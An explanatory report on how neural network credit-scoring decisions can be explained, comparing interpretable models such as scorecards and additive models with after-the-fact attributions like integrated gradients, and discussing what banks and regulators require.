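# Explaining neural network decisions: interpretable models, after-the-fact explanations and what financial regulators accept

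## What is to be explained, and to whom

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. A bank that trains a network on past loans can enter a new applicant's details and get an estimate of the chance that this person will default, meaning fail to repay. The bank compares the estimate with a cut-off and then lends or refuses. The estimate can be accurate even if nobody at the bank can say what in the application produced it. The applicant, the staff who check the bank's models and the public authorities who examine the bank will all want to know. Researchers have proposed many ways to explain such estimates, and lawmakers and regulators have set standards for what counts as an explanation.

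### A network small enough to check

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers call the units between the inputs and the final output "hidden".

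Suppose a bank knows three yes-or-no facts about each applicant and writes them as 1 for yes and 0 for no. D stands for debts above 40% of income, L for a late payment in the past year, and H for a credit history of under two years. The bank's network has a single hidden unit, and it gives the chance of default in percent:

chance of default = 4 + 4D + 6L + 2H + 10·ReLU(D + L − 1)

The last term is the hidden unit. The sum D + L − 1 is above zero only when D and L are both 1, so the unit adds 10 points only for applicants who have both high debts and a late payment. The bank refuses every applicant whose figure is above 15.

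| High debts (D) | Late payment (L) | Short history (H) | Chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 4% | lend |
| yes | no | no | 8% | lend |
| no | yes | no | 10% | lend |
| no | no | yes | 6% | lend |
| yes | yes | no | 24% | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 10% | lend |
| no | yes | yes | 12% | lend |
| yes | yes | yes | 26% | refuse |

The applicant in the bottom row, with all three marks on file, scores 4 + 4 + 6 + 2 + 10 = 26, and the bank refuses the application.

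Even here, "why 26?" is harder to answer than it looks. A late payment has no single effect, since it adds 6 points for someone with low debts and 16 for someone with high debts. The short credit history adds 2 points in every case but never moves anyone across the cut-off, so a full explanation of the score has to mention it, while an explanation of the refusal can leave it out. People who ask for "the explanation" of a credit decision seldom specify which of the two they mean.

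### Why having every parameter is not enough

A person can work through that formula in a minute, but real networks have thousands to billions of such terms. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, describes networks with several hidden layers in which thousands of parameters interact. It notes that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and cites an estimate that people can take in about seven rules at once.

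A network can be hard to explain even when nothing about it is secret. *Understanding understanding* (2020) describes a network as a function y = N(x, W), where x is the input, W the weights and y the output. Someone who has the file can write out the function and read every weight, but still have to guess what the network does. The weights also depend on accidents of training, such as their initial values and the order in which the examples are presented, so a single weight deep inside a large network is unlikely to represent a fact about borrowers.

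A ReLU network quickly becomes hard to read as hidden units are added. The network in the example computes the sum 4 + 4D + 6L + 2H when its hidden unit is off and −6 + 14D + 16L + 2H when it is on. A person can read either sum, but each further unit can double the number of sums. Ten units allow up to 1,024 on-off patterns, and fifty allow more than a quadrillion. Real applicants will produce only some of these patterns, but nobody reading the weights could keep track of which sum applies to which applicant.

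*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that understanding has so far required a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short list of rules for Go, and any small set would leave a lot of room for improvement. The code that trains a neural network fits on a few screens and is regularly taught to students, but the trained network is much harder to condense. Engineers cannot readily shrink networks that recognise photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and people cannot read even the shrunken versions.

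Lillicrap and Kording argue that networks are hard to summarize when the world they have learned from is hard to summarize. No principle generates the list of facts about balloons, for example: they are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a song has a red one. This reasoning limits their conclusion, because they expect good short models to exist where the world is simple. Whether loan default is simple, like tic-tac-toe, or complex, like Go, is an empirical question that their argument does not settle.

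Two leading laboratories that were trying to explain large language models completely, by breaking them down into readable components, have recently made that goal a lower priority. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully. The reasons given are that staff need tools now to catch and investigate unwanted behaviour, and that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their computation without writing it down. These models are vastly larger than a typical credit-scoring model, so the shift has only limited relevance to a network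 with a few thousand weights.

Opacity in this sense differs from secrecy, though the phrase "black box" covers both. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) uses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's definition of a black box as a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. A bank that buys a model from a vendor may face secrecy without opacity. This problem is common. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a British survey in which half the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models. Disclosure by the vendor would solve this problem, but it would not help with an opaque model, whose parameters a person can inspect but not follow.

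### Models to read, and explanations added afterwards

A lender can avoid opacity by using an interpretable model, whose structure lets a person follow how each input leads to the output. Or it can keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives two tests for a readable model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning by itself, which rules out models fed with heavily processed or anonymous inputs. The three-input network passes both tests. Lipton concludes that a model's size matters more than its family. A deep decision tree, a long list of rules or a linear formula with a huge number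 of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact network. Laub and colleagues likewise count a network as interpretable if its design shows exactly how each rating factor affects the price, even if no one can assign a meaning to every weight.

The example network is therefore, strictly speaking, an interpretable model. It is useful as a stand-in for an opaque one because anyone can work out what it computes and so check whether an explanation of it is true.

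Post-hoc explanations come in several forms. An attribution gives each input a number for its share of the output. The best-known attributions use Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all possible orders of adding the inputs. Another method fits a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have altered the decision, such as that without the late payment, the refused applicant would have scored 10 and the bank would have lent. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes such accounts, which describe how a model behaved and why, from attempts to show how it functions inside.

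"Explainability" and "interpretability" have no agreed definitions, which matters when regulators use them. For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, "explainability" concerns why a model produced an output, and "interpretability" concerns how its inner workings arrived there. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), nearly reverses this. It uses "explainability" for how the mechanisms work and "interpretability" for why the output was produced and what it means for the user. The FSI paper acknowledges the conflict in a footnote. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) records a third distinction, in which interpretability is a passive property of a model and explainability is an active property of the method that explains it. Many researchers use the words interchangeably. A bank that reads "the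 model must be explainable" in a rule therefore has to find out which definition the rule-writer was using. To avoid this confusion, the rest of this report does without both nouns. It uses "interpretable" only for models, and "explanation" for an account that somebody gives of a model or its output.

### True of the model, or merely convincing

A local explanation covers one decision, such as the refusal at 26, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. For the example network, the table is a complete global explanation. There is also a short one for the network's decisions: the bank refuses exactly those applicants who have both high debts and a late payment. With thirty yes-or-no inputs, the table would have more than a billion rows, so any global explanation that a person could read would have to leave things out. Local explanations are easier to get right, but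 an explanation of one decision may not apply to another. A late payment counts for 16 points in the refused applicant's case, but only 6 for someone with low debts.

Explanations also differ in whether they are true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a loan officer tells the refused applicant that the short credit history was the reason. This explanation is plausible, since lenders do worry about short histories, but it is unfaithful, because without the short history the network still gives 24 and the bank still refuses.

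Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and who assumes the explanation shows how the program actually reached its prediction. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes the same danger in medicine, where a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it may choose the wrong treatment.

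Inspecting an explanation more closely does not show whether it is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. Finding that users do better work with explanations does not show faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

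An explanation can also be faithful to the model but implausible. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. A faithful explanation of this prediction sounds absurd to a doctor, but the hospital needs it, because the pattern came from the more aggressive treatment that asthma patients had received. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive. The case also shows that a faithful explanation does not guarantee that the model is right about the world.

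Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming that an interpretable model escapes the problem by being its own explanation. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody has to verify. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that gives each word a weight. Researchers had read those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on the reading. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic can always find one. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose, and purposes vary with the person asking.

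### Who is asking

Some of the disagreement over definitions comes from differences in audience. Among the definitions that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect, the one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, concerns the people affected by an AI system's output. A 2021 definition from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, concerns what bank personnel can reasonably understand. An explanation could meet either standard without meeting the other.

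A rejected applicant wants to know why the bank turned this application down, whether it relied on a mistake, and perhaps what to do before applying again. These questions are local, meaning that they concern a single decision. "High debts together with a late payment" answers most of them, and the model's weights would be no use to the applicant. The applicant is also the person least able to tell a faithful answer from a plausible one, because they have no access to the model and usually see only one decision.

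The bank's validators are staff or contractors, independent of the developers, who check whether a model is sound and fit for its use. They need to know how it behaves across all applicants, including future ones. In the example, they would first examine the hidden unit. They would check whether past borrowers with both high debts and a late payment defaulted as much more often as the unit implies than the separate effects would suggest, and whether there were enough of these borrowers to tell. The validators can run the model as often as they like, so they can test an explanation as well as read it. An odd-looking result, like the one about asthma, is valuable to them, and an explanation method that hid it would do harm.

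The supervisor, a public authority that examines banks or insurers, asks whether the bank understands its model well enough to control it, whether the bank can prove this, and whether the results are lawful and safe to rely on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recall that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned as early as 2001 that a "black box" which a bank's own staff do not understand well gives no confidence in its estimates of default. They think a supervisor will seldom be able to say simply that a model is or is not explainable, and that how much explanation is enough depends on the context and on what the assessor requires.

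Supervisors' vocabulary also keeps changing. Following an executive order of October 2026, the OCC (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, in a framework for examiners that covers credit decisions among other uses. The term does not indicate how capable a given bank's model is. Under the framework, a simple rules-based program with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting, so an examiner who follows it will look first at what a bank lets its model do.

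## Choosing a model that can be read

A lender can avoid post-hoc explanations by choosing from several families of interpretable model, some of them older than neural networks. Depending on the family, the reader may have to add up points, follow a chain of questions or look up values on a set of curves. All of these models can grow too large to read, and researchers still disagree about how much accuracy a lender loses by choosing one.

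### Points, questions and rules

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes logistic regression as the industry's preferred method for estimating default. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the logarithm of the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment). Adding one unit to an input with weight β multiplies the odds by e^β, whatever the other inputs are, so a person can read each weight separately.

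A points scorecard replaces the weights with small whole numbers. The bank in the earlier example, which refuses only applicants with both high debts and a late payment, could give one point for each and refuse anyone with two. This scorecard would make the same decision as the network for all eight kinds of applicant, but it would not give percentages.

Good points are surprisingly hard to find. The obvious method is to fit a logistic regression and round the weights, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that this tends to produce inaccurate cards. An algorithm called RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped to develop, searches directly among whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the points that minimise

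average prediction loss + λ × (number of inputs with non-zero points)

The loss is large for confident mistakes, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to drop an input. One of the resulting cards predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Its five items include one point for two or more prior arrests and minus one for being 40 or older. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, 2 means 73.1% and 3 means 88.1%, so each additional point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

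A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that a reader works through until one applies. The example bank's list would need only one rule, which refuses applicants who have both high debts and a late payment, and the bank would lend to everyone else. Older tree algorithms pick the most useful question at each step and never revise that choice, and according to Rudin they may end up with 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. CORELS, an algorithm for rule lists, minimises the share of past cases that the list gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, a rule is kept only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long even on a small dataset, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them in advance.

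Even a short tree can mislead someone who reads an explanation off it. Suppose the bank's tree checked credit history first. The refused applicant's path would then be "short history, high debts, late payment", even though the short history made no difference to the decision. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations people find by inspecting an interpretable model can contain any number of such redundant conditions. It proposes having a program compute an explanation without them, which is very quick for trees and rule lists.

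### Curves that add up

A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives each input a curve in place of a single weight:

g(E[y]) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

E[y] is the expected outcome, here the chance of default, and β0 is a constant. Each f is a curve fitted to the data. Rising income might lower the risk steeply at first and then hardly at all, which a single weight cannot represent. The function g sets the scale of the sum, and for yes-or-no outcomes it is usually the log-odds. To read a prediction, a person looks up each of the applicant's values on its curve and adds the results. Some versions, called GA2Ms, also include terms f_ij(x_i, x_j) for pairs of inputs, which a designer can display as coloured maps.

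The example network is a model of this kind. D and L are always 0 or 1, so ReLU(D + L − 1) equals 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, exactly like the product of D and L. The network is therefore the same function as

chance of default = 4 + 4D + 6L + 2H + 10DL

which has one pairwise term and works directly in percentage points, with no rescaling by g.

Without the pairwise term, the best-fitting sum is 1.5 + 9D + 11L + 2H if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. Every estimate is then wrong by 2.5 points. For example, an applicant with a clean record scores 1.5 instead of 4, and one with all three marks scores 23.5 instead of 26. The bank would still refuse the same people, so it could use the simpler sum if it only accepts or refuses applicants. If it sets interest rates from the estimates, it would misprice every loan.

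Whether two inputs interact also depends on the scale. A short history adds 2 percentage points for every applicant, but it multiplies the odds by 1.53 for an applicant with no other marks and by 1.11 for one with both other marks. A log-odds version of the same model would therefore need more pairwise terms.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular way to fit the curves. As Schwartz and colleagues describe it, the algorithm fits a tiny tree that uses one input to predict the remaining error, then adds a small fraction of that tree to the model. It repeats this for each input in turn, cycling through all the inputs as many as ten thousand times. The trees for each input add up to one curve, which the software stores and plots. XGBoost, an opaque method that banks often consider, also adds up many small trees, but each tree may use several inputs, so nobody can sort them into one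 curve per input.

A neural additive model uses a small network for each curve. A plot of the curve shows everything its network does, so nobody has to read the weights. The insurance-pricing model of Laub and colleagues is of this type, and its training constraints drop unimportant inputs, smooth the curves and make chosen curves monotonic (only rising or only falling). *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports comparisons in which neural additive models did only marginally better than classical GAMs, and worse on some datasets, while EBMs did well throughout.

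Designers can impose monotonicity on opaque models too. A lender can then promise that one more late payment will never improve an applicant's score. This rules out some absurd results but does not make the model readable. Rudin describes a spectrum that runs from models with a light constraint of this sort to models in which a person can understand how all the inputs act together.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

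In a 2019 journal paper, Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models and stop explaining opaque ones afterwards. Part of her argument is that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be a copy of it, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong for one applicant in ten, nobody can tell whether it is wrong for a particular applicant. Jacovi and Goldberg's standard is that an explanation should be faithful enough for its purpose, and Rudin would presumably say that one wrong explanation in ten is too many for a bail hearing or a loan.

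Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule CORELS list using age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. However, COMPAS is a weak example of opacity in this report's sense, because Rudin thinks it would probably be readable if its owner published it.

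These points would do little to justify choosing a readable model if opaque models were far more accurate. Rudin argues that they are not usually far more accurate, at least when the data are well organised and each input means something. The argument relies on what Rudin calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best one. Any dataset is finite, so it can seldom single out one best model, and in practice very different methods often score about the same. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that a person can read. In the bank example, a scorecard, a rule list and an additive sum all reproduce the network's decisions, so they form a small set of this kind.

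The weak point in the argument is the claim that a large set of good models probably contains a readable one. It might contain none, or none that anybody can find, since Rudin concedes that the search is computationally hard. The argument gives lenders a reason to look for an accurate interpretable model, but they have to test whether one exists for a particular loan book.

Rudin also claims that interpretability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. Correcting these significantly improved the predictions, a benefit that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset doesn't measure.

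The paper then proposes two policies. The stricter policy would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder policy would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The milder policy seems easier to defend because it would produce the evidence that the dispute lacks.

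### The asthma rule

The pneumonia case that Lipton recounts is the best-known example of someone finding a fault by reading a model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The standard measure of such models is the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but the researchers judged the network too risky to use on patients.

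The reason came from a different model, a rule-based system trained on the same records. It had produced a misleading rule about asthma that anyone could read, and the rule reflected the extra care that patients with asthma received. The network had presumably learned the same pattern, but the more serious worry was that it had also learned others that no rule had revealed.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a GA2M. Asthma appeared as a separate term that lowered the predicted risk, and the model had similarly surprising terms for other serious conditions. A doctor could set such a term to zero or redraw it without changing the rest of the sum. In this case, the readable model was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with.

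Lending data can mislead a model in the same way. If a bank cut customers' credit limits after a first late payment, those customers might default less often than others, and a model trained on the records could treat a late payment as a sign of lower risk. An additive model would show this as a curve sloping the wrong way, but someone who knew the bank's past policy would still have to recognise the cause.

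### Accuracy on credit data

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which it told entrants to build an opaque model of default on home-equity credit lines and then explain it. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the size of the dataset as 10,459 rows with 23 inputs. One team, which included Rudin, instead submitted an additive model that scored groups of related inputs and combined the scores. The team won a special award, the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as opaque ones on these data, but Rudin is an interested party and the result comes from one fairly small dataset.

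Schwartz and colleagues got a similar result on loans from Lending Club, a US platform on which individuals lent to each other. They trained on loans up to July 2015 and tested on loans from August 2015 to December 2018, with 87 inputs and a default rate of about 20%. The EBM did slightly better than XGBoost, and logistic regression did slightly worse. Using more than the ten most important inputs did not substantially improve the results, and adding up to nine pairwise terms improved a summary measure of accuracy by at most 0.4%. They did not tune the models extensively, so the tiny differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

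Older and broader comparisons favoured complex models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which combining many models consistently raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. Schwartz and colleagues cite Alonso and Carbó, who found that machine learning could cut banks' regulatory capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. Savings of that size explain why banks keep trying opaque models.

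*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. TabPFN-3 performed best, with an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best boosted-tree method. TabPFN-3 is a large neural network that its developers trained in advance on many other tables. A lender does not train it further, but enters past loans with their outcomes, together with the new applicants, and gets predictions in a single pass. Additional experiments on subsets of the data also included logistic regression.

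| Data | Logistic regression | EBM | Boosted trees | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 | not tested |
| Six datasets, 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | not tested | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| The same six, 0.25% default | 0.689 | not tested | 0.683 | 0.718 |
| Nine datasets, cut to 750 cases each | 0.673 | not tested | 0.677 | 0.700 |

In the second row, logistic regression scores 0.054 lower than boosted trees, about the same gap as in the older benchmark. Boosted trees lose nearly all of that lead when defaults are very rare or there are few past cases. The gap may be so small in the Lending Club data because one of the most important inputs is the borrower's FICO score, which already condenses a long credit history into one number.

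The three gaps in the EBM column matter most for Rudin's argument. Baesens and colleagues tested no additive model, so their results show that a lender loses accuracy by using logistic regression, but not whether it would lose any by using an additive model. Evidence from other kinds of data suggests that the loss would be small. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new pairwise additive model ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods across 300 datasets of many kinds. In 40 harder tests, where the new cases came from a region left out of the training data, the additive model's performance fell less than that of LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method. That would be useful to a lender entering a new market, but the tests assumed that the underlying relationships stayed the same, and a recession may well change them.

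Besides ranking applicants well, a bank also needs accurate estimates of default rates. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. Baesens and colleagues note that this matters little when a lender only has to rank applicants, but a great deal when the model is used to manage a bank's overall risk. Banks can correct such errors by recalibrating the model.

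### Interpretable models that nobody can read

The additive models that score best on accuracy are often hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and pairwise maps of EBMs and similar models are so irregular that a practitioner can neither interpret them nor check them against what experts know. Koike's alternative allows only smooth single hills or valleys, 15 of them in the main tests. On a bicycle-rental dataset, where inputs interact strongly, its typical error was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairwise terms and 49.4 for one with them. Koike's model therefore gave readers a much simpler picture than the EBM with pairwise terms, but its error was about a third higher. None of the six datasets in the paper concerned credit.

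Pairwise terms are also easy to misread. In the EBM of Schwartz and colleagues, the map for loan size and income made small loans to high earners look riskier than large loans to low earners, which contradicts financial sense, although the separate curves for the two inputs looked reasonable. A pairwise term corrects those curves, so it may look unreasonable by itself even when the total is sensible. Readers have to add two curves and a map in their heads to see the total, which they can't do at a glance. Schwartz and colleagues suggest leaving such terms out where they gain so little.

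Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured how much predictive performance a transparent model loses when it is simplified. They began with an equation that predicted loan default by multiplying 42 inputs, each raised to its own power. Every part of the equation was visible, but it was too complex for anyone to take in. They scored each version by how well it ranked defaulters at the top of its list, on a measure where random ordering would get 0.10. The full equation scored 0.886, and a version with about seven inputs scored 0.885. Keeping only the direction of each input's effect lowered the score to 0.642. Turning each input into a yes-or-no condition with points lowered it to 0.329.

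That last figure overstates how much worse scorecards perform, since Lumadjeng and colleagues split each input at its median instead of looking for good cut-offs. The pruning result is more useful, because it shows how much of an unreadable formula can be unnecessary. The short version also reveals a limitation that is easy to miss among 42 inputs. The model relies on total interest received, the size of the last payment and the time since that payment, none of which exists when somebody applies for a loan. It could flag existing loans that are going bad, but a lender could not use it to decide whom to lend to.

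Lumadjeng and colleagues also asked 36 people which version they would use. Those who worked in finance or risk mostly preferred a sentence listing which inputs raise or lower the risk, while AI researchers mostly preferred points. Nearly all could say how a given input affected the prediction, but the survey did not test whether they could find a mistake.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether being able to read a model helps people use it. Across several experiments, about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting its output but no more inclined to follow its advice. When the model made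 a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its weights were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

This result counts against the assumption that a loan officer will catch errors because the model is readable. It is less relevant to Caruana's doctors or a bank's validators, who know the subject, have time to examine the whole model and are looking for faults. An interpretable model seems to help mainly during this kind of review, before anyone uses it on applicants.

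### Whether regulators should insist on simple models

Economists have made a different objection to Rudin's proposals. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) analyse a regulator who oversees a lender with somewhat different aims and can absorb only limited information about the lender's model. The regulator can either require models simple enough to read in full or allow complex models and ask for a limited explanation of each. They prove that requiring simple models is inefficient if the two parties' aims are not too far apart and complex models perform sufficiently better.

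Because a regulator can absorb only a little information about a lender's model, the choice of explanation matters. A description of the model's average behaviour, such as a list of the inputs that matter most overall, is generally a poor use of that capacity. The regulator does better to ask about the issue on which its interests conflict with the lender's, such as disparities between racial groups. When Blattner, Nelson and Spiess applied this approach to consumer lending data, complex models with targeted explanations did better than fully transparent ones by both the lender's and the regulator's standards.

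The economists' conclusion and Rudin's are less opposed than they look, because both depend on how much more accurate the opaque model is. If a readable model performs as well, the economists' condition fails and there is nothing to gain from allowing the opaque one. If the opaque model's AUC is 0.05 higher, forbidding it leads lenders to turn away more people who would have repaid and lend to more who will not. The economists also consider only how well the regulator can control the lender, not what the individual applicant is owed.

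*Stop comparing spells* describes two hypothetical models. One detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests from five understandable measurements, and the other detects 85% from hundreds of measurements combined in ways nobody can follow. The paper argues, much as Rudin would, that such gaps often arise because too little effort went into the readable model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues instead that many real problems cannot be modelled adequately in readable form. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

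### Tables, text and images

Much of this disagreement disappears once the type of data is specified. Ordinary loan application data is a table whose columns already have clear meanings, such as income, debts and late payments. On such data, a lender can expect to lose some accuracy with logistic regression or a short scorecard, but probably little with additive curves. However, nobody has yet published a comparison of those curves with the newest pretrained networks on a wide range of credit data.

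Text and images are different, because a single pixel or word means almost nothing alone. Rudin acknowledges that neural networks brought major gains in computer vision, and that a short list of relevant pixels would make no sense as a model. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a typical sparrow. Their accuracy came close to that of the ordinary networks they were derived from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the network learned its measure of similarity, so the result is only partly readable.

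Lenders increasingly use data of this second kind. Baesens and colleagues cite earlier work concluding that neural networks can improve credit scoring more by using new sources such as text than by making better use of the usual tables. They also point to PRAGMA, a network that the financial company Revolut pretrained on customers' transactions and event histories. A lender can have staff condense an applicant's complete transaction record into a few meaningful columns, such as the number of overdrafts in a year, and fit an additive model to those. That model can't use information the columns leave out, but a network that reads the raw record may find it.

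## Explaining a network by scoring its inputs

A lender that keeps an opaque network can use an attribution to see how much each input contributed to a particular score. In a linear formula, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains a logistic regression on Lending Club loans by multiplying each weight by the applicant's value alone, which is the same as setting every reference value to zero.

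Networks are harder to explain because their inputs can act together. In the three-input example, the refused applicant scores 26 and an applicant with no adverse factor scores 4, which leaves a difference of 22 points to explain. The separate effects of the three inputs account for 12 of them, and the hidden unit adds the other 10 because the applicant has both high debts and a late payment. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they divide those 10 points.

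### Gradients and removals

The attribution that takes the least computation is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. The software that trains networks already computes gradients, so a single backward pass through the network gives one for every input. For the refused applicant, the hidden unit is on, and the gradients are 14 for high debts (D), 16 for the late payment (L) and 2 for the short history (H). They add up to 32, which is 10 more than the change in output to be explained. At the reference, the hidden unit is off, and the gradients are 4, 6 and 2, which add up to only 12.

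Both sets are calculated correctly. A gradient describes how the network behaves close to one case, and it can miss changes in the output between the reference and that case. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If x counted late payments, an applicant with two would get a gradient of zero, although the late payments account for the entire output. This breaks a requirement the paper calls sensitivity, under which an input must receive a non-zero score if the applicant and the reference differ only in that input and get different outputs.

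Another simple method resets one input at a time to its reference value and records how far the output falls. It needs one extra run of the model per input and no access to the weights. Without the high debts the refused applicant would score 12, without the late payment 10, and without the short history 24, so the falls are 14, 16 and 2. Each fall correctly measures how much lower the score would be without that input. But the falls add up to too much to be shares of the total, because removing either the debts or the late payment switches off the hidden unit, and the method counts that unit's 10 points in both falls.

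### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed to average the gradient over the whole route from the reference x′ to the applicant x, instead of taking it at one end:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant, and the inputs move in a straight line between the two. In the example, D, L and H all rise from 0 to 1 at the same pace. The hidden unit stays off until D + L reaches 1, which happens halfway along the line. The gradient for D is therefore 4 in the first half and 14 in the second, an average of 9. The same calculation gives an average of 11 for L and 2 for H.

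These scores add up to 22, the full difference between the network's outputs for the applicant and the reference, a property called completeness. It matters most when the network's output is used as a number, and Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from people's credit records. In practice, developers approximate the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points, which usually takes 20 to 300 runs of the network. If the scores do not add up to the difference, the developer needs to use more points.

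The case for the method rests on axioms, meaning properties that any attribution ought to have, because its inventors could not find a satisfactory experiment. When an explanation looked wrong in a test, they could not tell whether the explanation was bad, the network was behaving oddly, or the test had fed it unnatural inputs. Besides completeness, the axioms include these:

- **Dummy:** an input that the function ignores gets zero.
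- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their weights are arranged.

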